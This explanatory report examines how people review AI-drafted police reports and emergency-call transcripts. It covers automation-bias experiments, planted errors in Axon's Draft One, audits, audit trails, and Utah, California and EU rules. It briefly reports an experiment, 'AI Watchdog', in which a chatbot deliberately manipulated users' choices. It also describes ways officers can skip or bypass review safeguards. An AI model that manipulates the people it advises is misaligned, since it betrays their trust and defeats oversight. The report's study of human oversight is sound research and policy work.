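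Supervisors rated how accurate a report seemed rather than counting its errors against the footage, so a false statement such as "had made threats that evening" might not lower the score at all. They may also have marked down true reports for a vague or stilted style. An analysis of the text found that the AI-assisted reports were more complex and harder to read.

Supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in each group, but this similarity is uncertain. If they evaluated all reports at about the same rate, only about 90 evaluations covered AI-assisted reports, so the difference in approval rates has a margin of error of at least 10 percentage points either way.

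The supervisors sent back nearly four in five reports, whether or not AI had helped write them, so they weren't simply approving everything. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, which makes sense for software that works only from audio, but they didn't reject them more often. Adams concludes that supervisors need retraining on what makes a good report. That may help, but a supervisor who wasn't at the scene can't tell from a report that it omits a broken window the officer saw.

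### Axon's own quality study

Axon's study reached a more favourable conclusion. The company compared 59 reports that officers had written on their own with 59 they had written using Draft One. It recruited 24 outside reviewers with backgrounds in law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion. Two reviewers scored each report from 1 to 5 without knowing whether the officer had used Draft One.

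| Measure | Officer only | With Draft One |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 (p = 0.033) |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 (p = 0.019) |

Multiple testing weakens the evidence for the two significant gains, just as it does for the supervisors' low accuracy scores in the supervisor study. Multiplying the p-values for these gains by five, the number of measures, gives 0.17 for terminology and 0.10 for coherence.

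Axon's comparison also wasn't randomised, so factors other than Draft One could explain differences between the reports. Axon selected the reports from customers who share data with it and matched them only loosely, by type of incident and length. Officers may have used Draft One for simpler incidents, or the officers who adopted it may have been better writers. Axon gives the number of reports as 118 in the description but 113 in the results.

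The biggest limit is that none of the five measures covered accuracy. A fluent false statement can score 5 for both clarity and suitable terms. Reviewers rated completeness by whether the report contained everything needed to understand the incident, so a report might have seemed complete even if Draft One had left out a suspect's denial.

A further analysis counted the energetic words that reports used about suspects, such as "run" instead of "walk". These words were less common in the Draft One reports, which Axon says may better protect the presumption of innocence. That would be an improvement if officers tend to exaggerate, but "walked" is an error if the suspect did run. Word counts can't distinguish a corrected exaggeration from an error.

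Comparing reports with the footage would settle such questions. The US Justice Department's COPS Office quotes a police chief who plans to do this in monthly audits. If his department also audited reports written without AI and published the error counts for both, the results would be better evidence of accuracy than either set of ratings.

### What an officer can vouch for

An officer who signs a report confirms that it is true, which is difficult if the draft includes details the officer doesn't remember. Fortune (2024) describes an Oklahoma City sergeant who received a draft eight seconds after asking for it and called it "100% accurate". The draft included the colour of a getaway car, which another officer had mentioned but the sergeant didn't remember hearing.

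The colour may well have been right, since a recording can pick up things a busy officer misses. But the sergeant couldn't confirm it from memory. After reading the draft, he might also have come to believe he had heard it, much as listeners heard a suggested phrase in David Bain's breathing. If a lawyer later asked him about the car, he could sincerely repeat what the software had written.

Some sign-off statements do not account for this difficulty. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* describes a case from Gilbert, Arizona, in which the officer confirmed having reviewed the Draft One report in detail and stated that it accurately represented "my recollection of the reported events". That recollection would be independent evidence of what happened if the officer formed it before reading the draft, but a recollection formed afterwards may come partly from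 the draft itself.

The court commissioner in that case gave the report limited weight because he didn't know how much of it the software had written. He released the suspect in a drink-driving case where a state trooper had used a competing product, Truleo, and had added a statement that all the facts came from the officer's account. The original account wasn't in the file, so the commissioner had nothing to compare the report with. Draft One has a similar gap because, according to EFF, it doesn't save its first draft.

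Arnold Ventures' *A process and outcome evaluation of automated body worn camera review technology* outlines a randomised trial of Truleo's software for reviewing body-camera footage at three Arizona police agencies. The trial's outcomes include officers' opinions, the software's own ratings of their professionalism, and how many stops they make, none of which would show whether a written report is true.

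Reviewers may also check drafts less carefully over time. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, warns that officers may read the first few drafts closely and then relax after dozens of good ones. He offers no data, but a calculation illustrates how this could happen. If one draft in 50 contains a serious error, about two officers in three will get no such error in their first 20 drafts (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

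Those officers would have learned from experience that the drafts are reliable, and at 98% they mostly are. But they would not have learned about errors they overlooked, so an officer who missed two omissions in those 20 drafts would feel just as confident. ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026) reports that Phoenix police are trying to keep officers alert with a version of Draft One that puts a deliberate error in every draft.

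## Review procedures that make checking more likely

The planted errors in Phoenix give officers a reason to read each draft. Other procedures control when reviewers see the machine's output, which details they have to confirm, or who else checks their work. All of them take time, and researchers have tested few of them on transcripts or drafted records.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

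Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing the machine's can notice when the two differ. A call-taker could choose a category for the call before the screen shows an alert, and an officer could write down the main events before opening the draft. This helps with commission errors, where a reviewer accepts incorrect output. It helps less with omissions, because an officer who forgot a second car won't notice that the draft leaves it out too.

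Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked which ingredient contained the most carbohydrate and what should replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the other three, participants either answered first and could revise after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it.

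Researchers call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. The table shows how often Buçinca and colleagues' participants identified the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion with forcing |
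|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, although people who had no AI did far better on those questions. The overall figures barely differ, probably because forcing also made people reject some good advice. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the averages imply the following accuracy when the suggestion was right:

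suggestion at once: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72

suggestion with forcing: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67

The five-point loss is a rough estimate, but it applies to three times as many questions as the 19-point gain, so it cancels most of that gain. The face-matching experiment described earlier showed a similar trade-off. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a right one.

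The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. A 30-second wait would be hard to justify during a cardiac arrest call. Participants found the forced versions more complex, and those who liked a version less tended to do better when the AI was wrong.

People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of their answers that had both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. For other participants, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

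*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors worked on written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the model's opinion. The three-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). Doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case and the others took 631, a difference that could also be due to chance.

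This is only weak evidence against answering first. The model alone scored close to 90%, and Everett and colleagues planted no errors in its advice, so doctors who deferred to it usually did better. The trial doesn't show which order is better when the model makes a serious mistake.

It did find that doctors' answers could influence the model's. When doctors answered first, the model received their answers along with the case and was instructed to form its own view before considering them. In 48% of the sampled cases, its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen any answers. Software should therefore save the reviewer's first judgement without showing it to the model. Otherwise, the model may agree only because it has copied the reviewer's mistake.

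Saving that judgement also lets researchers measure over-trust. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of AI for examining lumps in the thyroid gland, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Researchers can then count changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. Because Everett and colleagues saved doctors' first answers in their trial, they could see that scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after doctors consulted the model and fell in 12.

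Draft One follows only part of this procedure. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), officers can dictate or type details before the software writes the draft, but the software works those details into the narrative and doesn't store the originals. It also displays suggestions based on the transcript on the same screen, so the officer's account may not be independent even at that stage. An agency that wants an independent recollection has to save one before the officer opens Draft One.

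Patients may accept diagnostic AI more readily when the doctor looks at its output only after making an independent assessment. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people read descriptions of medical consultations, and their aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor worked in this order.

### Asking the reviewer for reasons

A simpler procedure is to leave the output on the screen and make the reviewer write something before accepting it, but recent results are discouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate their choices. Without any intervention, people followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. A warning next to the recommendation cut this to 53.7%, but when people also had to write a reply to the warning, they did not do detectably better than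 with no warning.

Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. *AI Watchdog* suggests, but does not test, that people who have to reflect on a decision may find reasons for what they already wanted to do. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to counter a biased AI in decisions about mental health emergencies. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions encouraged people to question the AI's reasoning, but people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

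The traffic light in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which gave doctors information about each recommendation, had better results. Showing reviewers where to look may help them more than telling them to think harder.

### Listening before reading

To check a doubtful passage, a reviewer can hide the transcript, play the audio, write down what they hear and only then look at the machine's version. This is meant to keep the transcript from priming what they hear. The experiments with David Bain's emergency call give a good reason to hide the text, but they don't show how many machine errors the procedure would catch.

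Having a reviewer transcribe the audio themselves and then compare the result with the automatic transcript is slow, so it is more practical for ten seconds of unclear speech than for an hour-long interview. If the two versions differ, the reviewer needs to replay the audio, because their own version may be the wrong one.

Reviewers can do this only if they have access to the recording. Draft One can show the recording and its transcript beside the draft. But people in a new user role can't play recordings unless an administrator gives them permission, though they can still read transcripts and generate drafts. If an agency overlooks this setting, its officers could be checking a draft against the same transcript that produced it, including any errors in it.

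### Confirming critical details one by one

Software can prompt the reviewer to confirm names, addresses, doses and negations separately instead of approving the whole text at once. This is meant to catch a wrong detail in an otherwise good record. Confirming eight details at 15 seconds each would add two minutes to a review.

The wording of these questions affects whether reviewers check the recording. In the call about the brother, a box labelled "Confirm: has made threats tonight" would repeat the mistake and encourage the reviewer to click without listening. A better form would ask "Has he made threats tonight?", leave the answer blank and include a button that plays those few seconds of the call. Forms also need some fixed questions, such as whether the patient mentioned an allergy, because questions based on the draft can't cover anything the draft left out.

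A button that plays the audio behind a transcript passage could make reviewers much more likely to check it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that people rely less on an AI's recommendation when checking it takes less effort than doing the task themselves. A reviewer who has to search through 20 minutes of audio for one dose is more likely to accept the dose in the transcript.

Draft One has a limited version of this procedure. Officers can't submit a report until they have dealt with every prompt for missing information, and according to the guide, they should check the name and date at the top. An officer can complete both steps without checking the other statements in the draft.

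Agencies can also require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words in a draft. In a 400-word draft, the lowest setting means 40 words. Moving words around counts, so an officer could meet the target without correcting any facts. Restoring the "no" in "no threats" would count as only one word. If the draft was already accurate, the officer would still have to change 40 words and might introduce a mistake.

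### A second reviewer

Suppose a batch of drafts contains 100 errors and each of two reviewers misses half of the errors they could find. If their misses are independent, the number left is

100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25

If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval, relaxes and catches only 20% of the remaining 50 errors, 40 are left. Hiding the approval removes this influence, but it doesn't make the misses independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of 50 easy errors and 90% of 50 hard ones. Each still misses half overall, but the number that both miss is

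50 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 41

The second reviewer now costs as much as the first but removes only nine more errors. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* describes a related limit in eye screening, where someone who settles disagreements between an AI and human readers can correct the AI's errors only if the readers haven't made the same ones.

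If two people read the draft transcript about the brother, both will probably miss that it left out the word "no". It would be better for one to read the draft while the other listens to the call without seeing any text. The listener also needs enough time, which the busy co-pilots in Skitka's flight simulator did not have.

### Sending only doubtful cases to people

An organisation that can't check everything may send only low-confidence cases to reviewers. Suppose it processes 1,000 transcripts a week, sends the 200 with the lowest scores to reviewers and files the other 800 unchecked. If 30% of the low-confidence transcripts and 3% of the others contain a serious error, 60 of the transcripts sent to reviewers and 24 of the unchecked ones have errors. If reviewers catch the errors in half of those 60, 54 transcripts with errors remain.

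Better reviewers won't find or fix those 24, which contain the confident errors, because the software doesn't send them the transcripts. These errors may include fluent inventions, or words misrecognised in the severe noise that made Whisper overconfident. If the recogniser is also overconfident with a particular accent, too few of those speakers' transcripts will be checked.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the high-confidence transcripts as well. A 5% sample would be 40 transcripts a week. If 3% of transcripts contain a serious error, the sample would include an average of 1.2 of them (40 × 0.03). In about three weeks out of ten it would include none (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30), so one week without errors is little evidence that the error rate is low. After ten weeks, the organisation would have checked 400 transcripts and could expect to find about 12 with errors, enough for a rough estimate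 of the error rate, provided the checkers listened to the recordings. Checking the sample corrects very few errors, but it can show that the organisation needs to send more transcripts to human reviewers.

Organisations can also route cases by how much harm an error could do. By default, agencies can't use Draft One for felonies or for incidents that led to an arrest, although they can remove these restrictions. Such a rule applies even when the software gives an error a high confidence score. An officer can get around it by entering a different type of incident, but the software's log would record the change.

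### Planting errors in the draft

When an agency turns on seeded errors in Draft One, the software adds "obvious errors" after the officer inserts the draft into the report. The guide's examples include a spy network run by squirrels and a suspect whose fate depends on rock-paper-scissors. The officer can't copy or submit the text until these errors are gone.

Inserting obvious errors into a draft report, such as out-of-place mentions of squirrels, is meant to stop officers from approving it without reading it, and takes little time. But an officer can skim the draft for the errors, delete them and sign without checking any facts against the footage.

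Seeded errors can also help estimate how many real errors a reviewer missed. Suppose someone plants ten errors, and the reviewer finds eight of them along with 12 real ones. If the reviewer finds real errors at the same rate of 80%, the number of real errors is

12 / 0.8 = 15

The reviewer has therefore missed about three real errors, but only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Absurd planted errors are easier to spot, so using them overestimates the share of real errors the reviewer catches. If the 12 real errors found are only 40% of the total, there were 30, and 18 are still in the text.

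Ten planted errors are also too few for a precise estimate. Finding eight is compatible with a true detection rate of about 44% to 97%, which would put the number of real errors between 12 and 27.

Two reviewers can make the same kind of estimate without planted errors by using the errors one finds to test the other. If the second reviewer finds ten real errors and the first found 12, including eight of those ten, the first reviewer's estimated detection rate is 80%. The estimated total is again 15 (12 ÷ 0.8).

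This estimate is too low when some errors are hard for both reviewers to spot. In the earlier example with easy and hard errors, each reviewer finds 50 errors, and 41 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together the reviewers have found 59, so they would conclude that about two errors remain, when 41 actually do.

The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* suggests planting the kinds of errors that AI is likely to make. It says Axon's planted errors may be less effective because they are so different from these, but that this needs testing. It also describes a more realistic exercise at Carnegie Mellon University, in which experienced police officers corrected reports containing invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement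 that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI-generated text, and they might be more careful with a real case.

If an officer misses a realistic planted error in a live report, such as a mention of a knife that wasn't there, it could become evidence. Absurd errors, such as squirrels, don't carry this risk. Software could block the report until the planted sentence is gone, but this check might fail if the officer rewords the sentence and keeps the knife. Using copies of closed cases avoids the problem, although officers would then know they were being tested.

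Another obstacle is that police agencies may not accept these safeguards. The ACLU (2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding that the planted errors got "not-great feedback" from agencies. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) says that agencies have also turned off tools that show which reports AI wrote. An optional safeguard may not last if its users find it annoying.

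### Audits and training

In an accuracy audit, an auditor compares a random sample of finished records with the recordings. This measures real mistakes, including omissions, and covers records that the reviewer approved without changes. The main drawback is the time it takes, since checking one report may mean watching an hour of footage.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that police in Boulder, Colorado, tried monthly comparisons with video, while police in Oklahoma City compared AI-generated reports with ones officers wrote. Such checks may be uncommon. A 2025 study of seven US police agencies found that none had ongoing training or scheduled accuracy audits.

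Small audits can detect a serious problem but not a modest improvement. If five of 50 reports contain a serious error, the estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. Audits of 50 reports before and after a new procedure couldn't reliably show whether it had halved the error rate.

An audit of finished reports counts only the errors that the reviewer missed. EFF found that it is often impossible to tell which parts of a Draft One report the software wrote and which the officer wrote. To calculate how many errors officers catch, an auditor needs the original draft and the edit history as well as the final report.

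Training can use errors found in audits. In Skitka's experiments, training worked better when it covered the mistakes people make. The Federation of American Scientists proposes teaching officers which mistakes AI tends to make, but says researchers still need to find out what training works.

In one of its examples, prosecutors in King County, Washington, received an otherwise excellent report that named an officer who hadn't been at the scene. An officer checking whether the report described the suspect correctly could easily overlook that name.

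### Limits on workload

A cap on the number of drafts per shift is meant to reduce skimming, but it requires more staff or slower work. The cap has to allow time to look for omissions as well as to read the draft. A standard Draft One narrative has 300 to 500 words, which takes about two minutes to read at 200 words a minute. Watching all the footage of a half-hour incident would take 15 times as long.

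The evidence for caps is indirect, and extra time doesn't guarantee better checking. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. They may have spent the extra time studying its recommendation instead of looking for evidence against it. A cap is more likely to help if reviewers have a specific task for the extra time, such as playing the recording for every name, dose and negation.

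## Audit trails and the laws that require them

Some errors get past review. If one turns up months later in a court case or a complaint, someone has to find out whether the recogniser, the language model or a person introduced it, and what the reviewer could see at the time. An audit trail can show this only if the organisation stored the necessary records before anyone knew there was a problem.

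### What an investigator needs

The recording matters most because it is the only item in the file that doesn't depend on software or memory. An investigator also needs the raw transcript with its confidence scores, the version and settings of each program, the software's first draft, every later edit with its time and author, each alert with the operator's response, and the final approval. Versions matter because vendors update their software, and the same recording may produce a different transcript a month later.

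An audit trail for the call about the brother might look like this.

| Time | Event | Stored details |
|---|---|---|
| 23:02:05 | Recording starts | Audio of both speakers |
| 23:02:31 | Recogniser writes a line | "my brother he is outside shouting and he has made threats tonight"; score for "threats" 0.84; recogniser version 5.2 |
| 23:02:33 | Screen shows an alert | "Threat of violence"; score 0.81; threshold 0.70; classifier version 3.1 |
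| 23:02:40 | Operator 118 accepts the alert | Priority changes from 3 to 1 |
| 23:09:05 | Language model writes a summary | First draft, 90 words, including "had made threats that evening"; model version 2.4 |
| 23:09:30 | Operator 118 edits the summary | New text: the house number |
| 23:09:41 | Operator 118 approves the summary | Final text; no audio replay |

Suppose the brother complains that the police treated him as a violent man. The investigator plays the recording and hears the caller say "no threats". The "no" is already missing from the raw transcript, so the recogniser made the mistake and the language model repeated it. The operator's only edit added a house number, so the operator didn't write the false sentence. The alert appeared seven seconds before the priority changed, and a threshold of 0.85 would have prevented the alert. The centre can also search for other calls transcribed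 by version 5.2 of the recogniser.

Without the recording, the transcript and the summary would match, and the threat would look real. Without the raw transcript, the investigator would know that the summary was wrong but not which program to fix. Without the first draft, the operator might be blamed for a sentence the software wrote.

The log also has to record whether the screen displayed each alert that the software computed. In the Copenhagen trial, the software hid about half of its alerts by design, and a log without that detail would have made dispatchers appear to have ignored messages they never saw.

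Even this record can't show whether the operator heard the "no" on the phone, or would have raised the priority without the alert.

### What logs reveal about checking

Organisations can also use logs to study how staff review drafts in general. Most measures taken from logs can show that a check was skipped, but not that it was done well. An officer who approves a 400-word draft after 15 seconds almost certainly didn't read it all, because that would mean reading 1,600 words a minute. If the draft stays open for ten minutes, the officer may have read it closely or answered another call. Some reports in the Manchester trial stayed open for so long that they heavily skewed the average.

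Replay logs have the same weakness. A reviewer who played no audio didn't check the draft against the recording, though they may have remembered the conversation well. Even a reviewer who played the audio may have been looking elsewhere or heard the word the transcript led them to expect.

The share of text a reviewer changes is even harder to interpret. Restoring a missing "no" barely affects it, and an officer who dislikes the software's style can rewrite half the draft without correcting any false statements. If an agency requires reviewers to change a minimum share of the text, the figure mostly reflects that rule.

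A supervisor can infer little from one unedited draft, because the draft may have been right. A low edit rate over many drafts is more informative. Suppose one draft in ten needs a correction, and an officer finds every error. The chance that this officer leaves ten drafts in a row unchanged is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so ten unedited drafts are weak evidence of carelessness. For 40 drafts, the chance is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, which would give a supervisor good reason to investigate. But the officer may handle simple incidents for which the drafts are usually accurate. To know how many corrections to expect, the agency has to compare some of that officer's drafts with the recordings.

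Counts of overruled alerts need outcomes in the same way, because the log alone doesn't show which alerts were false.

A signature is the least informative record of all. If the software requires one on every report, careful and careless officers will both sign, so a signature can't be used to tell them apart. It is still useful for establishing who is responsible.

### Draft One's record-keeping

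It can matter a great deal who wrote a sentence in a police report. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Ferguson (2025) notes that the report is often the only official account of an incident and that it influences charges, detention and plea bargains. He is especially concerned about misdemeanours and minor felonies, which get little further investigation. Draft One's default settings exclude felonies and arrests, which keeps the software's errors away from the gravest charges but concentrates its use on incidents that few people are likely to look at again.

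Ferguson contrasts a narrow view of the police report, as a tool for processing cases, with a broader view in which it also helps hold the police accountable. A correct final text might be enough for processing cases, but accountability also requires knowing how the text was produced.

For most of Draft One's first two years, nobody could find out from the software which sentences of a police report it had written. In July 2025, EFF reported that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window and that no log identified those sentences. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" only to show that they are listening. If the police report presented this as a confession, nobody could tell from the records whether the software or the officer had misinterpreted it.

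Agencies also had trouble finding out which reports the software had helped write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in each report, so it could search for the words "Draft One". It found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Axon already had this information in its internal records, and it exported the data for police in Frederick, Colorado, when they struggled with a journalist's request.

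An Axon product manager said at a public event that the company discarded the drafts because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Each extra document does add work, since police and prosecutors may have to find, review and hand it over. But the drafts that are most troublesome to disclose, those that differ from the final report in ways that help the defence, are also the ones defendants most need.

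Another Axon representative compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version of a report they type themselves. EFF answers that one person writes all of those versions, while a Draft One report combines text from two sources. EFF seems right, because a Draft One report is more like one that a colleague wrote for the officer to sign, and an investigator would want to see what the colleague had written. The word processor comparison is more persuasive for the officer's later edits, which come from one person.

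The product has changed since EFF's investigation. In its May 2026 guide, Axon describes a setting that keeps the original draft, gives its planned release date as December 2025, and says the setting supports new laws that require drafts to be kept. The setting is off by default so that, according to Axon, agencies don't store drafts before updating their policies. It is available only to US law enforcement. EFF's main finding therefore still holds for US agencies that leave the setting off and for agencies in other countries.

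When the setting is on, the software saves the draft that the officer sees before inserting it into the report, but not the edited versions. An investigator can compare the first draft with the final report and see that someone changed "had made threats" to "had made no threats", but not whether the officer corrected it on first reading or after a supervisor sent the report back. The saved draft doesn't contain any planted errors, because the software adds those later.

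A less obvious gap is that Draft One doesn't save the details officers dictate or type beforehand, only the fact that they provided some. If the first draft mentions a knife that nobody mentions in the footage, the officer may have seen the knife and added that detail, or the language model may have invented it. The retained draft looks the same either way, but saving the officer's notes as well would show where the detail came from.

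Agencies can now find Draft One's users more easily. The guide describes a report that lists usage for everyone in an agency, and in its July release notes Axon (2026) announced a single page that combines the separate audit trails. The logs record who requested a draft, from which footage, for what type of incident, and the exact statement the officer signed. With the new setting, they also record when someone downloads or deletes an original draft. The Draft One entries don't show how long the officer spent on the text or whether they played the footage.

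Officers whose agency uses another company's records system copy the text out of Draft One, and they can also copy up to half of the draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software asks them to sign. EFF also found that Axon had told the Frederick police about a bug that had, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass the safeguards against unread drafts.

### What Utah and California require

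Utah acted first, when its legislature passed SB 180, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The law's sponsor, a former prosecutor, knew of several agencies in the state that already used Draft One, according to Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025). The table compares SB 180 with California's SB 524, now section 13663 of the California Penal Code.

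| | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 7 May 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Documents | Police reports and other law enforcement records | Official reports |
| Disclosure | A disclaimer in the document | A fixed sentence and the name of each AI program, on every page or in the body of the text |
| What the author certifies | They have read and reviewed it for accuracy | They have reviewed it, and its facts are true and correct |
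| First AI draft | No requirement | Agency keeps it as long as the report |
| Record of the user and the source footage | No requirement | Agency keeps it as long as the report |

Both laws also require agencies to have a policy. Utah's must list the permitted tools and tasks, explain why review is important, and warn staff that they may face discipline for breaking the rules.

Under Utah's law, a defence lawyer would learn that software helped write a report and that an officer claims to have checked it. California's law would also let the lawyer see what the software wrote. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California law on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. In a California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the state's public defenders' association argued that police narratives too often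 become the default truth even when they contain errors.

The court commissioner in the Gilbert case described earlier wasn't satisfied with disclosure alone, because he couldn't tell how much the software had contributed. If the first draft had been kept, he could have compared the report with it. Gilbert police told ABC15 that they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised this concern, so other courts may be satisfied with less.

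Disclosures can also be misleading. Two days before the arrest in Gilbert, the county attorney's office sent police agencies a sample statement in which the officer says that AI helped only with grammar, organisation and clarity, and that the officer provided all the facts. An officer who used Draft One on body-camera audio couldn't honestly sign it, because the software takes facts from the recording. The statement might be true of someone who asked a chatbot to tidy up their own notes.

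California's law is stricter, but it covers only part of the example record at the start of this section. It requires the agency to identify the footage but not to keep it. If other rules allow the agency to delete the footage before an investigator sees it, the investigator will have only the draft, the final report and the name of a deleted file. They could see that an officer changed "threats" to "no threats" but not which version was right. The law also doesn't mention the transcript, the software version or the edits between the first draft and the final report.

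Its definition of AI could leave another gap. The section covers software that drafts narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it might not apply to an officer who pastes typed notes into a general chatbot. Utah's definition covers any program that generates text.

The law puts the duties on the agency, while an earlier version, according to a California State Assembly analysis, required the program itself to keep the audit trail. An agency therefore can't excuse a missing record by saying that its product didn't store one. EFF pointed out that agencies would need a new version of Draft One, their own copies of the drafts, or a different product. Axon's new setting makes the first option possible, but the agency still has to turn it on and choose the right deletion rule. One rule deletes each draft along with its footage, and Axon's guide advises against it for agencies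 that have to keep reports longer than footage.

Axon's default texts also don't match the California law. By default, the officer signs a statement that the report accurately represents their recollection, but the law requires them to verify that the facts are true and correct. The default footer repeats Axon's statement and omits California's required sentence, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." Agencies can write their own versions, but officers can delete the footer before submitting a report.

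The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have gone further by making police agencies publish which safeguards they require, leave off or let staff bypass, including planted errors and minimum edits. The Senate passed the bill 28–0, but it died in the House on 6 March, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy (2026).

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of software, but most of its requirements apply to systems that it classifies as high-risk. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, or triage emergency patients (European Union, 2024).

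Three articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, matter most for human review. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. For emergency calls, it doesn't explicitly require logs to contain the raw transcript, the confidence scores or the alerts that an operator dismissed, so vendors may keep quite different records.

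Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output.

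Making staff aware of automation bias is a modest goal, and a single slide about it will probably have little effect, since general reminders to verify did little in the flight simulator. Design requirements could have more effect, for instance if they lead a vendor to put the audio next to each alert.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is long enough for most internal reviews, but a trial or lawsuit may start later. A deployer can keep logs for longer if the purpose justifies it.

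None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before the original date of 2 August 2026, and entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, which include those for emergency calls
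- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates

The 2024 text includes medical devices among those products, so the later date could apply to some diagnostic software. Software that only drafts clinical notes may be subject to neither date.

It isn't always obvious which emergency software is on the list. *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) has a section on emergency calls, and the European Commission gives examples on its AI Act help pages. Software that transcribes a call live and checks it for signs of a life-threatening emergency is high-risk, even if it only assists the call-taker. The Copenhagen software closely fits this description. Software that only transcribes poor-quality calls and picks out keywords is not in this category, because it doesn't evaluate or classify the call.

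In the call about the brother, the program that raised the "threat of violence" alert would probably be high-risk. A product that only transcribed the call and marked the word "threats" probably would not be, even though the missing "no" in the transcript could lead an operator to send the same two officers.

In another of the Commission's examples, software transcribes and summarises an interview between an official and someone applying for public assistance, and the summary helps decide whether the person gets it. The Commission considers this exempt from the high-risk rules if the official was present, can check the summary, and treats it as supporting rather than decisive. The official's memory of the interview makes checking easier. But the exemption removes the logging duties on the assumption that the check works, and it will be hard to find out whether it does without logs.

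### Privacy and the monitoring of staff

Keeping more records also preserves more mistakes about people. If an officer corrects a draft that wrongly describes a man as making threats, a California agency must still keep that draft for as long as it keeps the report. Under the law, the draft doesn't count as the officer's statement. This protects the officer more than the man, whose name may come up in later searches of old drafts. Axon marks retained drafts as AI-generated, which should help a reader who sees the whole document.

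In one of Axon's records systems, expunging a report also deletes its original draft. But drafts that an officer created by dictation alone, without footage, can't be deleted from Axon Evidence. If an agency seals part of a report and redacts the narrative, the software deletes the entire original draft unless someone downloads it first. A California agency that doesn't download the draft could lose a document it has to keep.

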